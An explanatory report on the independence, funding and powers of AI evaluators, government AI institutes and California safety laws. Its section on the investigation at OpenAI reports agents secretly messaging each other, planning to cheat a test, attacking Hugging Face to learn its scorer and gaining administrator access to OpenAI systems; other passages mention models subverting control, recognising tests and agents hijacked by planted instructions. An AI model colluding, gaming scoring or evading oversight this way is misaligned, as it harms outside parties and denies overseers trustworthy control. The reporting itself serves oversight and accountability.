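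METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It depends mainly on foundations and wealthy individuals, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's first large grant was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*.

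METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a significant amount of money. It could pay to use the models on public sale, but it cannot buy early access to unreleased ones. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, and the developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download for free.

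METR can see a lot when companies cooperate. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave it unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, METR said at the time. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public facts METR could include in the public version, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

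OpenAI had more control over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that June. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. A company with this power could remove a damaging finding without readers finding out.

There is good evidence that METR will still criticise a company that gives it access. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from AI automating the company's research was under control, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic kept working with METR and gave it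 much more access that autumn. However, the dispute was about reasoning and did not put a product launch at risk.

Other groups disagree with METR about payment. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in established industries. Accountants, for example, charge the companies they audit. A company may choose the auditor least likely to embarrass it, but a field that depends on donations may stay too small to check every important model.

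AVERI is an auditing nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, who used to run OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies. It took no compensation for an audit involving Google DeepMind, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay for audits through a common fund. If someone other than the companies chose the auditors, no company could punish a critical auditor by hiring a different one.

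### Six days at OpenAI

METR's hardest assignment was investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be trying to misbehave. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, six days in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) says they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

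Investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. The public had more reason to believe this account from investigators who had read the records than from OpenAI itself.

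OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigators could cover. They could not examine earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, or whether its training had made the agents so ready to cooperate with one another. As a result, they could not establish the root cause of the agents' behaviour, though they could describe it in detail.

After the Hugging Face attack, agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. By 19 July they had administrator permissions on the system that held the messages, so they could have changed or deleted some before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not check, because OpenAI had excluded the second break-in from their remit and they had no transcripts from it.

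OpenAI widened the investigation when they asked. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and in August OpenAI gave them 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first batch. They estimated that the two sets together covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

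Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, and nobody could have read them all in six days. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the attackers' point of view. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's disguised attempt to insert malicious code was deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that the model had lied to them but admitted they might not have noticed.

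OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model involved. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they marked in the text.

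They admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They said they stood by their substantive conclusions. Their situation resembles that of the hypothetical evaluator who softens a report to keep its access. Their worry did not depend on a threat from OpenAI, and it extended beyond METR's own relationships to the whole industry's behaviour.

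A month earlier, METR had said that a fuller investigation would require tracing the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the company's planned remedies would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

### The embedded evaluators

The incident also strengthened the case for putting evaluators inside companies permanently. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Models can be dangerous while a company uses them internally, and a model's safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. A finished model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

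On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would host such evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies had started by the end of November, on very different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had moved into its offices, with desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. It encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR can publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

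OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and Apollo as assessors, along with Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings.

| Evaluator and host | Scope | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices generally | No customer data, lawyers' communications or, usually, model architecture |
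| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a second test of its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control and whether OpenAI would notice (six people, four months) | Selected models and records, and mostly pre-approved staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (six weeks) | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
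| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI's programme clearly falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to HeadTopics. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's objection matches the terms the assessors have published.

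Apollo can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo might establish this from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can tell the public that it declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

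Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but said the arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the earlier, stronger promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, but cited a report that Goodfire had turned down a possible sale to OpenAI for more than $5 billion, so the company is probably not just trying to please a buyer.

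The companies have some legitimate reasons for caution. Anthropic worries that details of its model designs could leak through evaluators who also work for competitors, so METR's team there cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Small nonprofits are also attractive targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information.

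On paper, METR's arrangement with Anthropic gives it real power over the company, but no other evaluator has that level of access. Groups in a lower tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also decides who gets access. In September it declined to let the British government's testers examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

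It is too early to judge the results. If Apollo started on the day of the announcement, it will finish in mid-March 2027 at the earliest. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give evaluators too little access or ignore their findings when making decisions.

### Epoch AI, FrontierMath and Mechanize

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI, got into trouble over a contract it had not disclosed. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a test of original, extremely difficult mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the test's creation.

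Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know this. After an Epoch contractor complained online in January 2025, it emerged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding some solutions as a check.

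Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored around 10% when Epoch tested it in April, but OpenAI had changed the model since December and had probably used more computing power in its own test. Even if the score was fair, the secrecy did harm, because people who used FrontierMath to judge how fast AI was improving couldn't take OpenAI's role into account if they didn't know about it.

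Epoch now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to its data. It still works for AI companies, and did two more FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. It says it insists on full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, because it expects to need more money if AI does well. That is sensible financial planning, but it gives an organisation people trust for neutral figures on AI a small stake in the industry's success.

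In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other former Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces where AI companies can train their agents. Critics who had thought of Epoch as part of the AI safety movement felt betrayed, because its research had apparently helped prepare people to speed up AI.

Epoch describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world, and says that some of its projects may help advance it. By that standard, founding Mechanize was not a betrayal, though donors may have expected something else. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given Epoch about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That total is roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch discloses an amount. Epoch therefore depends far more on Coefficient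 Giving than on any AI company for its grants, though it does not publish what AI companies pay it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also put pressure on groups that accept no support from them. In 2025 OpenAI used its court case with Musk to subpoena at least seven nonprofits, most of which had criticised its restructuring. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and a court can punish a group that ignores one.

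Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena from OpenAI at home while he and his wife were having dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, received a subpoena for information about the group's funding and its contacts over OpenAI's restructuring. Both groups said they had never taken money from Elon Musk. Johnston later said the subpoena had made it hard for his group to get insurance.

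Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company's subpoena of Encode by saying that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for the opposition and whether Musk was coordinating it. These were fair questions, since Musk was suing OpenAI while running a competitor. But they are a weaker explanation for why OpenAI wanted Encode's messages about a state safety bill, which was not at issue in the case. Joshua Achiam, then head of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

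Legal work on the subpoenas was a minor expense for OpenAI, but it might occupy a nonprofit with a handful of employees for weeks. Calvin and Johnston both responded by criticising OpenAI more loudly, but anyone thinking of starting a similar group would still have noticed the burden.

### Open Philanthropy and its grantees

When Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. It also disclosed that both men worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, who became president of Anthropic, and he joined the company in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic.

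Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, found the wider pattern worrying. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes him as saying that if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

Some people in the movement claim that grantees learn from these connections what not to say. They say that grants shrink for groups that say something strange or embarrassing or work with conservatives, though nobody at Open Philanthropy forbids anything. One critic thought that attacking OpenAI had become safe after the 2023 board crisis and that mixing praise with criticism was fine, but that telling Anthropic to stop was still slightly risky. He described part of his account as speculation.

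Others replied that the field is small and that Open Philanthropy funds few technical groups, so a rejection doesn't prove a blacklist. Some of its caution may also have kept inexperienced campaigners from doing harm. Moskovitz has said he wants more large donors to join him, which would help groups he doesn't want to support. The claim is hard to prove because it concerns what people decided not to write. One could test it by comparing how often groups with and without Open Philanthropy's money criticise Anthropic, but any difference could arise because the funder prefers groups that already agree with it.

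METR's list of donors does not include Coefficient Giving. People in the field say METR has mostly avoided the funder's money because of personal conflicts of interest. This protects METR's independence, but it also means METR takes a large share of the money available from other donors, which leaves smaller groups even more dependent on Coefficient Giving.

### Money from AI companies' shares

The next donors may be much richer and have much closer ties to the AI companies. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Many early employees also pledged shares to charity under a scheme in which the company added to their donations. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI and in 2025 promised an initial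 $25 billion for health and making society more resilient to AI.

The table estimates what these holdings could provide if each paid out 5% of its value a year, roughly what American law requires of most private foundations. It uses a round $1 trillion for Anthropic's value and $852 billion for OpenAI's. The only founder's pledge it includes is Dario Amodei's, based on his stake of about 2%.

| Source | Value of holding | Paid out each year | If a tenth goes to AI safety |
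|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $250 million |
| Dario Amodei's pledge | $16 billion | $800 million | $80 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $213 billion | $10.7 billion | $1.07 billion |

The last column totals about $1.4 billion a year. An informal estimate from before these pledges put the AI safety field's spending at around $400 million a year, possibly including the companies' own work. The three sources could match that by giving less than 3% of their payouts to safety. METR's $71 million, a large sum for an evaluator, equals about two days of the OpenAI Foundation's hypothetical annual payout.

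These sums are very uncertain. None of the pledges reserves a fixed share for AI safety, and Anthropic's fund could spend all its money on medicine. Share prices can also fall, and selling a very large holding quickly will push the price down.

If the money does arrive, it will create a new kind of dependence. A safety group that persuades the government to delay Anthropic's next model might also reduce the value of the shares that fund its salaries. One Anthropic employee who pledged half of their equity acknowledged this source of bias, but thought their own shares hardly mattered because colleagues would give much more to similar causes anyway. That is more reassuring about the employee's motives than about the field, because all of that money depends on the same company.

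Donors could weaken the link by selling their shares early and letting people with no connection to Anthropic choose the grants. METR's rule would still exclude gifts that Anthropic's employees make or direct. But METR also accepts money from pooled funds, whose managers decide where to send many people's donations. If Anthropic's employees gave to such a fund and its managers chose METR independently, the rule as worded might not apply. METR could refuse that money too, but it would then compete for staff with groups that had accepted it.

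## Government AI safety institutes

Private evaluators depend on donors for money and on companies for access, while a government office can draw on taxes and, in principle, legal powers. In November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States both announced institutes that would test the most advanced AI models. Neither government gave its institute the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

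### Two offices without legal powers

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

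| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, with no statute of its own | Part of NIST, with no statute of its own |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
| Staff | More than three times the American number | Small, with no permanent head in late 2026 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements with five developers |
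| Power to block a release | None | None |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put British funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put it at about eight times. The figures differ mainly because Transformer counted a two-year government loan as part of CAISI's funding and the Associated Press did not. CAISI is poorly funded on either count. In six months of 2026, METR alone raised commitments worth nearly five times CAISI's funding for the whole year.

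Both offices test models with the companies' permission. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements. The older ones were with OpenAI and Anthropic and dated from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

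Companies often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can learn little about a chatbot's chemistry capabilities if it refuses every question about nerve agents. With the refusals switched off, they can measure those capabilities, then switch the refusals back on and see how hard they are to get around. Government testers can also use secret information about weapons that a private evaluator would never see, and CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings. A company therefore gets something useful in return for access, but it faces no penalty for declining.

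### The new names and what left the remit

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

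eWeek called this a significant departure from the original mandate, which had ranged from social harms such as bias to the loss of human control over AI. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. If both men were right, the government had mostly deleted a part of the mandate that the institute had never put much effort into. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications.

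The remit still included the danger that most worries the AI safety movement. In a written statement later that month, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduced, Kyle said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain could not afford to ignore this.

The American change, which commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025, went further. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would keep making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also become the industry's main point of contact in the government and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary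 regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI therefore had to defend companies abroad while looking for faults in their products.

CAISI was also to look for hidden malicious behaviour, but the statement mentioned this only in connection with adversaries' AI systems. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. CAISI could have studied such behaviour, since its remit allowed it to look for vulnerabilities in American systems, but readers of the 2025 statement would not have expected this to be a priority.

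Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, instead called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both descriptions fit the text, because the testing continued but the government changed its stated reason for it.

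### From Bletchley to Delhi

The summits changed in the same direction. At Bletchley, dozens of countries, including China and the United States, signed a non-binding declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, dropped "safety" from its title but secured more from companies, 16 of which promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking these commitments.

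Governments also agreed in Seoul to link their institutes in an international network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members included Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, but not China. They jointly tested the same models in several languages to find out whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages. In December 2025 the network, too, removed "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

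France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not AI safety. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing statement. The British government said it refused partly because the statement did not deal adequately with national security. Kyle gave his Munich speech three days after the summit ended. India's AI Impact Summit followed in February 2026.

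In *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nadesalingam argues that industry has taken over the summits. He reports that about 150 academics attended the one in Delhi, along with many hundreds of people from industry, who dominated the more prominent platforms. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, held a roundtable with chief executives but no equivalent for universities. Nadesalingam compares the summits to a trade fair, with rows of company stands and firms lobbying governments to use more AI.

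Nadesalingam's figures show who attended, but not who set the agenda. Host governments set it, and France and India both wanted AI industries of their own. Nadesalingam is an associate professor, and his main complaint is about the treatment of academics. A summit with more academics would not necessarily have paid more attention to catastrophic risk. Companies were also prominent from the beginning. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, broadcast a conversation with Elon Musk at the time of the Bletchley summit.

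At the Seoul summit, companies made promises that outsiders could check. They were asked for little at the later summits in Paris and Delhi, which added nothing comparable. Companies benefited from the change, whether or not they had sought it.

### How CAISI stopped publishing

In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was fighting the administration over military use of its models. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned a few months later.

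In May the Commerce Department removed the announcement of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements from its website. In June national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Cairncross wanted security officials to have more say over testing. Some of his colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

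That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, showing that the government could take an American model off the market. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Yet Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI also had only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

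In August, the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the administration had also not disclosed the measures testers would use or when companies would start. That month, Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

By late October CAISI had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press reported that it was still not publishing its research, and that the head of NIST was also its acting director. Two unnamed former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

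Publication was the only way CAISI could penalize a company on its own. Since June it has been able to warn other officials privately, but they can ignore its warnings.

A law could make CAISI harder to push aside. In June a House committee considered a bill that would write CAISI's existing functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI companies. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. More money would buy better tests, but officials could still disregard the results unless a law made some decision depend on them.

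### Lobbying, politics and China

OpenAI, the company whose lobbying is best documented, wanted a stronger CAISI. It discussed with officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power, and published a policy blueprint that called for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities. This makes it hard to blame OpenAI for the loss of publication.

OpenAI had selfish reasons to defend CAISI as well as good ones. It had worked with the staff since the Biden years, and they could not delay a product. The likely alternative was a process run by security officials, who might delay one. A weak regulator can suit a company better than a strong one or none, because it can vouch for a product but can't block it. But OpenAI also asked for CAISI to have more responsibilities, which suggests it wanted more than lenient oversight.

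The government also brought in industry's outlook through its appointments. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both venture capitalists, led Trump's AI policy until they stepped down in 2026. Sacks warned that overzealous testing, whoever carried it out, could slow the release of new models. One would expect that view from a technology investor, but Trump chose him, and a president who wants light regulation can appoint someone who agrees without being lobbied.

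The change of president explains the renaming of the American institute much better than lobbying does. On his first day back in office, Trump cancelled the executive order that had directed much of Biden's AI safety policy, and Lutnick attacked his predecessors' approach when he announced the new name. The dismissal of Burns also looks political. The administration had its own quarrel with Anthropic, though a commercial rival of the company might have welcomed the dismissal too.

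Britain's case is less clear. Labour won power in July 2024, kept the institute that Sunak's Conservatives had created and renamed it the AI Security Institute seven months later. There is no evidence that Anthropic asked for the new name, although the government announced a partnership with the company on the same day. A separate unit made that agreement, which covered public services, science and economic growth. The US government's attitude is more likely to have influenced the change. Vance had dismissed the subject of AI safety in Paris three days earlier, which gave British ministers an obvious reason to call the same work "security", although no published document makes that connection.

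Rivalry with China expanded CAISI's remit. Its June 2025 instructions include assessing adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign models and the state of international competition. That September, it published a comparison of American models with those from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The finding may well be right and is useful to anyone choosing a model, but it is also good advertising for American companies.

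Officials took control after an American company built models that could carry out serious cyberattacks, so China was not the reason CAISI stopped publishing.

### What the tests changed

The best evidence of the British institute's work in 2026 is in the companies' own documents. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI, because some of its results may have been too sensitive to publish. But Transformer also judged that the British institute routinely found weaknesses that other government agencies missed.

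The British institute's work on GPT-5.6 is a fair example of what it can do. OpenAI voluntarily gave the institute access, the institute found weaknesses, and OpenAI disclosed them. Disclosure is a modest result, since a company can list a weakness without fixing it. The American government delayed GPT-5.6, but Transformer did not mention the British institute among those who influenced that decision.

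An earlier case shows that such testing can change a product. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of it about half the time and use websites the user had logged into. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI said some of these reports led to engineering fixes.

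These repairs required little of OpenAI, and it had good reason to want them, since customers will not trust an agent that strangers can take over. Ethics staff inside companies won similar changes when they presented a harm as a fault in the product. Neither institute is known to have persuaded a company to give up a launch it wanted.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that companies had not released. In March it also agreed to help federal agencies judge AI tools for their own use (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). In October the data company Scale AI published a test of the risks of AI in chemistry, produced with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The technical work continued, and outsiders could still see some of it, but not CAISI's judgements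 of particular models.

Those judgements would be most useful for agents, which act over many steps. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents behave in the real world. Older tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, for example. But an agent might book the right flight and still send the passenger's card number to the wrong website, and only someone who examined every step would notice.

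### The case for a security remit

Defenders of the new names argue that governments would only keep funding safety work if it focused on security. A minister can cut a programme on algorithmic bias with little controversy, but few want to explain after an attack why they closed the office that tested whether AI could help people make biological weapons. The American institute could easily have been closed when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order. Under its new name, it kept testing for the same main dangers and extended its agreements from two developers to five.

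The argument is stronger for Britain, whose institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025 the institute got an interim director from GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. These connections give the institute some influence over policy, though it has no legal powers over companies.

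A focus on security also has drawbacks. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, because the AI Now Institute saw the government turning towards military uses of AI that carry serious risks of their own. People harmed by biased algorithms also lost a government tester that had promised to examine the problem.

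In the United States, the security argument helped to stop CAISI from publishing its findings. Lutnick had put it in charge of unclassified evaluations, but a civilian office that published its results was in a weak position once officials decided that those results were matters of national security. A White House security memo in June listed the officials responsible for AI threats and left CAISI out. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter subjects it to executive discretion and secrecy. Others think that working closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, but that would not restore public access to its reports.

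A security remit has not guaranteed access in Britain either. On the day of the renaming, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would continue to work closely with the institute "to research and evaluate AI capabilities in order to ensure secure deployment". Nineteen months later, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

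## Safety laws and industry lobbying

Companies can refuse to work with the British institute or CAISI without penalty. Since 2024, AI companies, investors and safety groups have fought over a handful of state bills that would add penalties. California has considered two such bills, and comparing them shows fairly precisely which duties the companies escaped, though not always why.

### California's two bills

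Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, on the same date a year later. Both bills set the threshold for powerful models at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
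| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train, and of expensive modifications of such models | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | A written protocol, and reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or similar harm | A published framework, which the company must follow |
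| Shutdown | Ability to shut down every copy the developer controls | None |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor, from 2026 | None |
| Liability | No release if the risk of such harm is unreasonable; the state can sue | No duty of care; the state can sue over broken disclosure rules |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on the gravest risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

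SB 53 allows much smaller fines than SB 1047 would have. If a company broke the law after using $500 million of computing power to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. SB 53 allows up to $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every 12 minutes during the first nine months of 2026.

SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 in one respect, because California can fine a company whose violation has hurt nobody, such as one that ignores its own published framework. Under SB 1047, the state could collect those fines only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 therefore gives legal force to a framework that used to be voluntary, but the company still writes it. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had written a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling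 Policy. He took this as proof that a company will give the state one document and use another "for real".

Before SB 53, a company found to have broken its own safety framework risked only bad publicity. In February 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

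### Who wanted the stronger duties removed

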